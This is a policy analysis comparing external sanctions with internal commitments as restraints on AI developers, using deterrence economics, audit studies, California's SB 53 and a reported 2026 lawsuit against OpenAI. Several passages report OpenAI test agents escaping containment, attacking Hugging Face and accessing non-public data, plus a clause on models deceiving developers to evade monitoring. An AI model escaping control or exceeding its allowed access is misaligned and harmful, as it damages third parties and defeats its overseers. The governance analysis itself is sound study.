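# Do external sanctions or internal commitments better restrain those who control and oversee powerful AI systems?

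## What is being compared, and who has to be restrained?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A few executives at each company decide what to train, how to test it, when to release it and how much of the test results to publish, though their boards can overrule them. Governments buy the models and write the rules that developers must follow. Auditors, committees and outside watchdogs try to check what everyone else is doing.

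Two kinds of restraint might keep these people from misusing their position. An external sanction is a loss that others impose, or credibly threaten to impose, on an actor for what it did. An internal commitment is a rule that the actor holds as its own and would follow without such a threat. Scholars of law, economics and politics have long argued over which works better on citizens, officials and firms, and most of the concepts below come from that debate.

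### The actors and what they could do wrong

Executives and owners have the most direct control. They could release a model they know to be unsafe, or hide the test results that show it. They can also do harm before any release. In July 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI, for about two and a half days. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed by the California Attorney General's Office, alleges that OpenAI deliberately strips protections from its models while it trains and experiments on them, and that in the weeks before the attack it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped. No court has ruled on these allegations.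 In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appears to single the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

A board is more likely to fail by omission, either approving what the executives propose or never asking to see the tests. Shareholders give it little incentive to do otherwise. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, saw little reason to expect them to object when a firm profits at the expense of outsiders.

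Governments can misuse AI as customers and as regulators. An official could use a model against the population, for surveillance or to stay in office, and could punish a developer that refuses to help. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, an essay by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, describes an early 2026 dispute in which Anthropic's chief executive resisted the use of the company's models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense classified the company as a "supply chain risk", which some commentators saw as political retaliation.

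Overseers, the people and bodies whose job is to check the rest, also have to be restrained. An auditor might sign off on a test it never examined, or stay quiet to keep its access. Funding is an obvious weak point. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what may stay up on Meta's platforms, gets its money from a trust to which only Meta contributes. The essay holds that this has not compromised the board's independence, but its author is hardly neutral. Restraining an overseer is even harder when the overseer is a government.

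### Three kinds of sanction

A legal sanction is a fine, a damages award, an injunction or a criminal penalty. In the California suit, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the conduct he calls a public nuisance.

A reputational sanction is a loss of customers, investors, staff or standing because others think worse of the actor. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publish, including those on "loss of control" dangers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The accusation becomes a sanction only when it leads to such a loss, for example when a customer leaves or an engineer turns down a job because of it.

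An institutional sanction comes from a body with formal power to remove the actor, veto its plans, or cut its authority or access. The definition also covers cases where people the actor depends on withdraw their work. OpenAI faced the threat of an institutional sanction when it sought to restructure, because California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state and could contest the plan. After a year and a half of investigation and long negotiations, the attorney general's office announced concessions in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The office said these would ensure, among other things, that "safety will be prioritized", but it sued thirteen months later.

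Grant and Keohane identified seven mechanisms that hold powerful actors to account in world politics, and noted what the actor loses under each one. These mechanisms fit fairly well into the three kinds.

| Kind of sanction | Mechanisms listed by Grant and Keohane | What the actor stands to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Legal | Anything from some of its authority to its liberty, under criminal law |
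| Reputational | Market, peer, public reputational | Capital or cheap capital, the support of similar organisations, prestige |
| Institutional | Hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal | Career prospects, freedom to act, office, budget |

Their concept of accountability is narrower than "sanction" as used here. For them, one actor holds another to account only if both recognise the first actor's right to set standards, judge and punish, which rules out sheer coercion. A sanction requires no such right, so a retaliatory blacklisting counts as one. A developer can therefore be sanctioned for keeping a commitment as easily as for breaking one.

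They also separate accountability, which always operates after the fact, from checks and balances, which stop an action by requiring someone else's consent. Impeachment is an example of the first, and the presidential veto of the second. Both count as "institutional sanction" here. The prospect of dismissal gives an executive a reason not to release a dangerous model, while a board that must approve the release can block it whatever the executive's motives.

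### Commitments, promises and self-binding

Cooter, in *Expressive Law and Economics*, distinguishes between treating a legal sanction as a price, an external constraint to weigh against the benefits of the act, and holding the obligation as an internal value. An actor has internalised a commitment only if they would keep it even when breaking it would be profitable and nobody would ever find out.

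That last condition separates conscience from concern for appearances. *The Law and Economics of Guilt and Shame* (Ayres, Bankman and Hemel 2025) adopts psychologists' distinction between guilt, which needs no audience, and shame, which arises when other people observe the wrong. An executive who dreads a hostile newspaper story is responding to a reputational sanction, even if the thought makes her feel sick. *Creating and Enforcing Norms* lists guilt among the sanctions that enforce norms, because it too penalizes violations. This report instead treats guilt as part of internal commitment, because the comparison here depends on who imposes the penalty.

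A stated commitment is a published promise. The main examples in AI are safety frameworks, in which developers set out which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Publishing a framework shows very little about whether anyone at the company has internalised the promise, because customers, recruits and legislators all like to see one, which gives a company without that conviction much the same reasons to publish. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of sincere developers publish a framework and 90% of insincere ones do. Seeing a framework then multiplies the odds that a developer is sincere by only 95/90, or about 1.06.

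Conduct under pressure is more informative, though still hard to interpret. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its framework the central pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Its chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were racing ahead. This could mean that nobody had internalised the pledge, or that people at Anthropic sincerely wanted to reduce danger but had changed their minds about whether the pledge did so.

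A binding device, by contrast, is an arrangement by which an actor ensures that its own later breach will be penalized or impossible. Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he expected to want to steer towards the Sirens. A saver who picks an account with withdrawal penalties does the same. Meta bound itself in part when it set up the Oversight Board and made the board's rulings on individual cases binding, though not its wider recommendations. Just Security describes a case in which Meta had to reverse its removal of an anti-scam video from the Taiwanese authorities.

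Someone may set up a binding device out of conviction, but it also restrains a successor who has none. The law can also make a stated commitment more binding. Bonta argues that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were deceptive. If a court agrees, publishing a promise and failing to keep it will carry a penalty in California, and frameworks will become somewhat binding, which their publishers may not have intended.

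### When does an actor refrain?

A single inequality puts sanctions and commitments on the same scale. An actor refrains from a breach when

g < pL + c

The gain from the breach, g, may be revenue from an earlier release, savings from skipped tests, a lead over a rival, or power itself. *Creating and Enforcing Norms* describes "automatic" penalties, such as the crash that follows from driving on the wrong side of the road. A developer whose faulty model wrecks its own systems suffers something similar. Because nobody imposes these losses, they are subtracted from g.

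The term p is the chance that others both catch and punish the actor, so it is low for a breach that everyone knows about but no one can prosecute. The actor decides based on its own estimate of p. L is the loss if punishment comes, and if the actor faces several sanctions at once, each adds its own probability times its own loss. The last term, c, is what the actor loses by breaking its own commitment, which is mainly guilt. Shavell (2001) points out in *Law versus Morality as Regulators of Conduct* that morality also works through the good feeling that comes from acting well, so c includes the loss of that feeling too.

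Ayres and colleagues use nearly the same formula for a person tempted to litter. The person litters only if the private benefit exceeds the sum of the guilt of breaking a moral norm, the guilt of breaking a law, and the fine multiplied by the probability of detection.

The probability of punishment, p, changes the expected penalty, pL, but not c, the weight of a person's own commitment. Suppose an executive gains 100 (g) by skipping a safety test, would lose 1,000 (L) if punished, and puts the chance of punishment at 5%. The expected penalty is 50, so she runs the test only if c exceeds 50. If she can skip the test where outsiders cannot see, and puts the chance at 1%, the expected penalty falls to 10 and c must exceed 90. To deter someone, the probability of punishment must exceed (g − c)/L. That threshold is 10% for someone with no commitment and 4% for someone whose c is 60, while someone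 whose c exceeds 100 needs no enforcement.

Neither restraint has to be sufficient alone. Ayres and colleagues give a numerical example in which the benefit of littering is 3, breaking a law adds 1 unit of guilt, and nobody enforces the law. If guilt at breaking the moral norm is below 2, people litter whether or not the law exists. If it is 3 or more, they don't litter even without the law. Passing the law changes what they do only when that guilt is between 2 and 3. The example also shows that the terms can move together, because a legal rule may raise c merely by existing. Whether penalties can also lower c is a separate empirical question.

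That model gives everyone the same values, a simplification that matters more for AI than for litter. *Guilt Used for Lawmaking is Heterogeneous and Dynamically Dependent*, a reply to Ayres and colleagues, discusses how guilt varies between people and over time. Ayres and colleagues had already stated in the original article that their main results hold in a version with a mixed population. That helps a legislature setting a fine for millions of park visitors, but does not help much when the restraint has to work on five or six chief executives, because one executive with an unusually low c can be enough for a disaster, whatever the average.

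### What the inequality leaves out

The formula describes people who know they are about to commit a breach, but many harmful decisions do not look like breaches to the people making them. California's phrase "ignored or missed" covers two different failures. Staff who ignored the signs of escaped agents made a choice that penalties or conscience might have changed, while staff who missed the signs made no such choice. The formula can still apply earlier, when staff decide how hard to look. Ayres and colleagues suggest that the prospect of guilt may deter negligence by making people take more care. But people will still make some mistakes, however much they care about avoiding them.

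Honest disagreement about risk is harder to fit into this comparison. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI has suggested that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that a future with widely distributed power is safer. Bonta blames an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. An executive who sincerely believes that broad release makes AI safer feels no guilt about a fast release, and might feel some about a delay. If her critics are right about the danger, her commitment to safety is real but makes her more likely to release AI too soon.

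Finally, groups make most of these decisions, and a group has no single g, L or c. The gain from an early release may go to executives with stock while the company pays the fine. The California complaint names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and a hundred unidentified "Does" (a standard placeholder) as defendants, but no executives. Conscience also weakens in a group, since an engineer can assume that the safety team would have objected, and the safety team can assume that the board had approved. Applying the inequality to a company therefore requires identifying which person could have stopped the breach and what that person stood to gain or lose.

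### What "better" could mean

The number of breaches is the simplest measure but the least useful for AI, because it gives a late report the same weight as the release of a model that helps someone build a weapon. A restraint could prevent most small lapses and still fail in the rare case where g is enormous, so the number of catastrophic breaches should count for more. Punishment after the fact is weak on this measure because it can deter a catastrophe only if those who might cause it expect to be punished, and it repairs little if deterrence fails.

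Sanctions and commitments can also be compared by how reliably they work when nobody is watching. As p approaches zero, so does the sanction term, however large L is, leaving only c as a restraint. Mansbridge's *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* (2008) reaches a similar result for elected politicians. It compares a sanctions model, in which voters monitor representatives and punish them, with a selection model, in which voters pick people who already have the right motives. She argues that selection is efficient when agents are hard to monitor, face unpredictable decisions and must act flexibly. Frontier developers fit that description closely. According to California, OpenAI learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack.

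In *Against Accountability*, however, Mansbridge accepts that relatively corrupt regimes need monitoring and the threat of sanction. She recommends selection only for relatively uncorrupt ones, where citizens can find representatives who act "gyroscopically", from their own motives. Selection therefore depends on distinguishing people who are committed from people who only sound committed, and most of the published evidence about AI executives barely helps to do that.

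The remaining measure is whether a restraint survives a change of leader. A commitment held only by one chief executive ends when she leaves, and her successor may have been chosen for other qualities. Laws and formal powers remain because they attach to the office, but they are effective only while someone is willing to use them. In California, that willingness can change with an election, because voters choose the attorney general.

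## When does a legal penalty deter someone powerful?

The idea of multiplying the probability of a punishment by its size comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. A difference in what people stand to gain and lose is therefore enough to explain why some of them offend, even if their motives are ordinary. The theory applies to an executive who skips a safety test as well as to a burglar.

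A punishment should deter more if it is more certain, more severe or quicker. For someone indifferent to risk, a 50% chance of losing $400 million deters as much as a 10% chance of losing $2 billion, since the expected loss is $200 million either way. People who enjoy risk respond more to a higher probability, while people who dislike it respond more to a heavier penalty. Becker noted that people with judicial experience generally think certainty matters more, and early estimates for seven American felonies supported this view. In his model, a stronger response to certainty implies that offenders on balance like risk.

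Stock options may push executives in the same direction. An option gains value as the share price rises, but its holder can't lose more than the option is worth. If either of those two fines would make an executive's options worthless, she should prefer the 10% chance of the larger one.

Legislators, however, are tempted to rely on severe penalties. Raising the probability of punishment requires more investigators, prosecutors and judges, while raising the maximum fine costs almost nothing. Becker thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts harshly but caught few offenders. He also thought harsh penalties might make judges and juries unwilling to convict.

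### What a fine has to outweigh

Consider an illustration with invented figures. A developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion breaks a rule by releasing a model early, and gains $200 million. The law allows a fine of 3% of turnover, or $600 million. Leaving aside conscience and every other sanction, the fine deters the company only if

p × $600 million > $200 million

so the chance of punishment must exceed one third. A fine of $1 million deters at no p. Even a company that was certain to pay it would keep $199 million, and would sensibly treat the fine as a licence fee.

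Delay raises the threshold, because people care less about losses that are far off. If the company discounts future money at 10% a year, a $600 million fine that arrives after five years is equivalent to a $373 million fine today, and p must exceed 54%. If the fine takes ten years to arrive, p must exceed 86%. The executive who made the decision may also have left by then.

Deterrence is easier when a court takes back the profit as well as imposing the fine. The company then stands to lose $800 million, and the threshold falls to 25%. Taking back the profit deters much less when the fine is tiny. With a $1 million fine, the threshold would be 99.5%, because a company that was caught would lose little more than it had gained.

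A fine tied to turnover can be too small to deter a breach, because turnover measures the size of the company rather than its gain from the breach. If the early release were worth $2 billion, perhaps because it secured a lead over a rival, the $600 million fine would not deter the company even if the fine were certain. A start-up with a turnover of $100 million would face a maximum fine of only $3 million, although it might gain just as much from the same breach.

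### How power weakens the penalty

Powerful actors can change the numbers in this calculation, most directly by hiding evidence. Someone has to discover the breach, prove it and impose the penalty. If each step succeeds 60% of the time, p is only about 22%, too low for the $600 million fine to deter the breach. An AI developer typically runs its own tests on its own computers and employs the people who understand the results. Its executives can also avoid creating evidence by never ordering a test whose result they might have to disclose.

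They can also try to influence the people who write or enforce the rule. Suppose the developer persuades the legislature to cut the maximum fine from 3% of turnover to 1%. The fine is now $200 million, equal to the gain, and cannot deter unless punishment is certain. Lobbying to cut the enforcement agency's budget would instead aim to lower p, the chance of punishment, and would attract less attention because the maximum fine stays the same. A government that buys the developer's models, or wants it to beat foreign rivals, may be easy to persuade.

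The third difficulty is that the people who make the decision often don't pay most of the fine. Suppose the chief executive owns 2% of the shares and will receive a $20 million bonus if the model ships early. With her $4 million share of the company's extra profit, she gains $24 million, while her share of the fine is $12 million. She comes out ahead even if the company is certain to be fined, although the other shareholders lose. The problem is worst where managers own little of the company and earn large bonuses for shipping early. A founder with a large stake and no bonus would have nearly the same incentives as the company. Prosecuting the executive herself, or taking back the bonus, would restore the deterrent.

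Finally, a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion could spend $100 million on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution saves society an expected $1 billion. But the company can lose at most $50 billion, so the precaution saves it an expected $50 million, which is less than the precaution costs, and the company has no financial reason to take it. A court cannot fix this by awarding larger damages after the disaster. Mandatory insurance might help, but only up to the amount the insurer could pay.

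### When punishment comes too late

Becker asked how many offences a society should permit, given the harm they do and the cost of catching and punishing people. He looked for the combination of penalty and chance of conviction that made the total loss smallest. This approach is reasonable for theft, because punishing one thief can warn others and a fine can sometimes compensate the victim.

Punishing one offender to deter the next is a poor way to prevent a harm that cannot be undone, such as a pandemic that a model helped someone to start. There might be no second case to deter, so the threat has to work the first time, on people who have never seen anyone punished for such a thing and may not believe it will happen to them.

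The law can avoid part of this problem by penalizing earlier conduct, such as skipping a required test or concealing its result. At that point the company can still afford the fine, and an injunction can still stop the release. But officials have to know in advance which omissions are dangerous, and a judge may hesitate to impose $600 million for a missing document when nobody has been hurt.

### Evidence on companies

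The studies closest to this question examine corporate crime, and they offer only weak evidence that punishment alone deters it. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, searched 41 databases and other sources and found 265 eligible studies of how laws, punishments and regulators affect corporate offending. They averaged the results separately by measure, by whether a study covered individuals, companies or geographic areas, and by whether it looked at offending at one point in time or followed it over time.

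The snapshot studies of companies that reported correlations allow the most direct comparison between single and combined measures. Positive numbers mean less offending.

| Measure | Results averaged | Mean correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive sanctions alone | 10 | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Regulatory policy alone, such as inspections | 18 | −0.061 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
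| Several kinds of measure combined | 6 | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

Only the combined measures had an effect on companies that chance would not easily explain. They also had such an effect on individuals, with a mean correlation of 0.096 across five results. The review presents this as its most promising finding, but it is easy to overstate. The combined figure for companies is barely higher than the figure for punitive sanctions alone, and the two intervals overlap almost entirely. A correlation of 0.114 also accounts for only about 1.3% of the variation in offending.

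Of the 25 averages in the review by Simpson and colleagues, 16 pointed towards deterrence and four were statistically significant. With that many tests, about one would be significant by chance. Studies with weaker methods tended to find stronger deterrence, which suggests that some of the apparent effect came from the methods. For regulatory policy, the result also depended on the type of statistic. The table shows a correlation with slightly more offending, but eight results that compared groups of companies averaged a large deterrent effect of 0.87 standard deviations.

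The team later published *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a narrower analysis of 80 results from 58 studies. It again found that combined measures consistently reduced offending by both individuals and companies. Among single measures, only regulatory policy had a significant effect on companies, and not in every type of study. The team recommended regular inspections together with some cooperation or education. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which appraises such reviews, has high confidence in Simpson and colleagues' review but low confidence in the later one, so the earlier review deserves more weight.

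Both reviews compare their result to responsive regulation, in which regulators match a varied set of measures to the offender. John Braithwaite, a scholar of corporate crime, has long advocated this approach. He commented on the later review in *In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite, 2016). He called the work diligent but acknowledged, even though the result favours his theory, that the underlying studies had limits for most of the tests.

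These findings are consistent with Becker's theory. Simpson and colleagues point out that corporate offenders generally run a low risk of detection and that fines are often smaller than the harm. Becker's theory predicts that such penalties will fail, as the $1 million fine does in the illustration. The reviews do show, however, that the penalties companies have actually faced do not reliably restrain them.

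### What happened when auditors were certain to come

Better evidence on certainty comes from an experiment that Olken (2007) describes in *Monitoring Corruption*. It covered 608 villages in Java, Indonesia, each about to build a road with public money, typically around $8,800. The usual chance of a government audit was about 4%. Before construction began, Olken told randomly chosen villages that auditors would definitely come. He assigned whole subdistricts to the audit or comparison group because officials in neighbouring villages talk to each other.

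Olken then had to measure theft that people had tried to hide. His engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. He compared the resulting cost estimate with what the village claimed to have spent. He also built four short test roads to measure how much material is lost without theft.

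In the comparison villages, about 27.7% of the reported road spending was missing. The certainty of an audit cut this by about 8 percentage points, or 30% of the original level. Estimates ranged from 4.8 to 9.1 points depending on the method, and the lowest was not statistically significant. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and Olken found no significant difference between villages that had received a first audit and those still waiting for one. The threat itself therefore seems to have deterred officials.

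Still, almost 20% of the money was missing in villages where an audit was certain. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages they visited, but these were usually procedural, such as a missing receipt or an irregular tender. Very little of what they found could have proved a crime, and village officials were rarely prosecuted anyway. Olken had made inspection certain, but punishment was still far from certain. The officials mainly risked embarrassment, since the auditors read out their findings at a public meeting.

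Some officials may also have switched to forms of corruption that the auditors did not check. Project officials' relatives got more of the jobs in audited villages than in unaudited ones, although Olken allows that honest officials might also hire relatives because they trust them to work harder. An AI developer that faces an audit of its pre-release tests could similarly move risky work into internal use before release.

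Ordinary villagers were less effective monitors than the auditors. Olken sent hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending, and attendance rose by about 40%, but total missing spending did not fall measurably. The invitations reduced missing wages but had no effect on missing materials, probably because workers check their own pay but leave it to others to check shared materials such as gravel. AI safety seems much more like the materials than the wages, because the benefit is shared and each person can leave the monitoring to someone else.

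### Brazil's audit lottery

Deterrence can also be tested in Brazil, where audits carry stronger legal consequences. Since 2003 the federal government has chosen municipalities by public lottery and audited how they spent federal money. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compared municipalities being audited for the first time with those being audited again. Both groups had the same chance of selection, so a difference in corruption should reflect the earlier audit.

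Municipalities that had been audited before had about 8% fewer acts of corruption, while ordinary mismanagement did not change. An audit also made later legal action, meaning a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction for misconduct, about 20% more likely. This increase was small in absolute terms, about half a percentage point, and came mainly in municipalities with a judicial district. But a conviction could be severe for a mayor, who then could not run for any public office for at least five years.

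The mayors seem to have learned from each other. Avis and colleagues found that in municipalities with local AM radio, each additional neighbouring municipality that had been audited reduced corruption by 7.5%. They found no such effect in municipalities without local media. A mayor who doesn't hear about a neighbour's audit has no reason to change their estimate of p.

To work out why the audits reduced corruption, Avis and colleagues fitted a mathematical model of mayors and voters to the data. In the model, fear of legal costs accounts for 72% of the reduction, and other channels, such as voters removing corrupt mayors, account for the rest. "Legal" costs here include every cost except losing an election, even damage to a mayor's reputation. The 72% also depends on the model's assumptions about how mayors weigh their options, so it is less certain than the 8% reduction itself, which is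 based on the lottery.

They also used the model to compare certainty with severity. A 10% increase in legal costs would lower corruption by about 9.8%. A 10% increase in the chance of an audit would lower it by 9.3% among second-term mayors and by 14.6% among first-term mayors, who also have to worry about re-election. For mayors with no election ahead, certainty and severity have about the same effect, as Becker would expect of people indifferent to risk. But the model already assumes that mayors weigh legal costs by their probability, so this result is not an independent test of Becker's prediction.

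### From mayors and factories to a few rich companies

In Indonesia and Brazil, people who expected an inspection behaved differently before the inspector arrived, even though corruption was common. This part of the results probably carries over to AI. Guaranteed inspections would also be far easier to arrange for AI than for local government. A Brazilian municipality had on average a 1.3% chance of being selected in any one lottery, because there were thousands of municipalities. A regulator overseeing five or six frontier developers could keep staff at each one all year.

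Proof and punishment would be much harder to guarantee with powerful AI. A national government is far stronger than a village committee or a small-town mayor, and Brazil protected its auditors. It hired them by competitive examination, paid them high salaries, had them work in teams and did not let them choose which projects to inspect. An AI regulator could copy those rules, but a developer could still outbid it for the few people able to judge the evidence. Experts may also disagree about whether a test was adequate, which makes the evidence harder to judge than that from a hole dug in a road.

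The penalties also differed. A Brazilian mayor risked his own career, whereas a fine on a developer falls mostly on its shareholders. This difference and the bonus example both support punishing executives personally, though the evidence on companies is less clear. Simpson and colleagues found a hint that, for financial crimes, punishing the company worked better than punishing individuals, but there were too few studies to be sure.

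The review has little evidence on the area that matters most for AI. Nearly half of its results concern environmental offences and 30% concern financial ones. Only one result (0.6%) concerns consumer safety violations, the nearest equivalent to releasing a dangerous model.

A 30% cut in missing money is a good return on an audit of village roads. But even if an effect of that size carried over to the control of powerful AI, most of the risk of catastrophe would remain. None of these studies measured a breach so rare and harmful that a single failure would outweigh all the successes.

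The small number of developers also means that every AI executive would follow the first large prosecution closely and revise their estimate of p when it ended. A Brazilian mayor, by contrast, needed a local radio station to hear what had happened to a neighbouring mayor. A heavy penalty could deter all the executives at once, but after a small settlement they would conclude just as quickly that the threat was empty.

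## What can the law do to AI developers, and has it changed their conduct?

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a law written specifically for frontier developers, took effect on 1 January 2026. In November the state sued one of these developers, but the title page of the complaint cites much older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. State officials had already said that the attack on Hugging Face fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

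### Duties and maximum penalties

Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. The law covers companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

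The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model could be dangerous, how it responds, and how it manages the risks of models it uses only internally. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are illegal, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

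SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety for models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The drawback is that developers set most of the rules they can be punished for breaking.

California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for them (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, 2025). An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, tied penalties to the cost of a model's computing power, with a maximum of 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. If that computing power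 cost $1 billion, the first fine could have reached $100 million.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 but will give developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report an incident. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Companies that provide the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission gained the power to fine these companies in August 2026.

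| Law | Penalties available from | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Share of $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | California attorney general | $1 million per violation | 0.005% |
| RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | New York attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.005% to 0.015% |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% |

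The last column uses $20 billion because OpenAI's chief financial officer said the company's annualised revenue for 2025 was above that level. At $20 billion a year, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, and the European maximum fine would be $600 million. Later estimates of its revenue are much higher, which makes the American fines even smaller by comparison. Even for the smallest company that SB 53 counts as large, a $1 million fine is only 0.2% of annual revenue.

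A $1 million fine can deter breaches that gain a developer very little. If writing up and publishing an assessment costs $50,000 in staff time, a 10% chance of the maximum fine is reason enough to do it. The fine no longer deters a developer when the assessment would reveal something that delays a valuable release, which is when the public most needs to see it.

### The first alleged breach of SB 53

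In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. It promised in the framework to assess each new model for four dangers: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign the model a risk tier from one to three for each. Forlini reports that OpenAI published no tiers for any of its three major releases between then and September, the last of which was its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project therefore alleges that OpenAI broke the law at least three times.

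OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, and described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices align with regulatory requirements. The Midas Project replies that the older policy contains no assessment for loss of control.

If OpenAI assigned no tiers, it seems not to have followed its own framework. If it assigned them privately, it may have followed the framework but still violated SB 53's separate requirement to publish summaries of the assessments made under the framework.

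The Midas Project can't take the question to court, because only the attorney general can seek the penalty. If he sued and won, the judge could impose at most $3 million by counting one violation per release. Counting each of the four missing tiers separately would raise the maximum to $12 million, or about five hours of revenue at the 2025 rate.

### The attack that SB 53 did not cover

Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which the company disclosed on 21 July.

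Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports the state's view that the attack did not meet the threshold for a report under SB 53. Under the statute's definitions, losing control of a model or having its weights (the numbers that determine how it works) stolen counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but only a risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage, qualifies as catastrophic. A cyberattack that injures nobody and costs less than that meets none of these conditions.

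Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring. It requires no injury, but the deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to elicit it. A developer could dispute both conditions at length.

Legislators created part of this gap on purpose. The California Assembly analysis lists an amendment that limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm. This is a serious weakness for loss of control, because an escape that hurts nobody could warn regulators of the danger, and SB 53 generally doesn't require the developer to report it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, has said that the governor should have signed the original one.

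On 21 August 2026, OpenAI proposed extending SB 53 to models in training or evaluation and requiring developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI had previously opposed the law and was the first major developer to request changes to it.

The proposal defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would include the attack on Hugging Face but not agents taking over OpenAI's own systems. The company did, however, separately ask for stronger protections against models that circumvent internal controls.

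The request for a law could be sincere. The company may also expect stricter rules anyway and want to write them, or want its rivals to carry the same costs. A company gives up little by asking for a law, so the request is weak evidence of its motive.

### California v. OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He filed the lawsuit on 16 November. It makes two claims, and as of mid-November 2026 no court had ruled on either.

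The first claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public its experiments were strictly controlled and constantly overseen, but failed to follow its own internal policies and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. It also alleges that OpenAI let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) gives an example in which OpenAI models allegedly accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack.

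The public nuisance claim doesn't depend on anything OpenAI said. A public nuisance is a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that unsafe testing threatens everyone who relies on a connected computer, and that this potential harm outweighs the social value of such testing. OpenAI could answer that its agents reached only a limited number of organisations, and that developers discover what dangerous models can do by testing them. A judge will have to decide how far a risk of future attacks counts as a present nuisance.

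California is asking for several remedies:

- an injunction, which Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says would force OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments;
- the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition;
- disgorgement, meaning that OpenAI would give up profits from the alleged misconduct; and
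- civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation.

The penalties could be trivial or enormous, depending on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 such incidents as one violation each, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it counted every person who saw a misleading assurance, and a million people had seen one, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. Disgorgement is also hard to predict, because someone would have to work out how much of OpenAI's profit came from unsafe testing.

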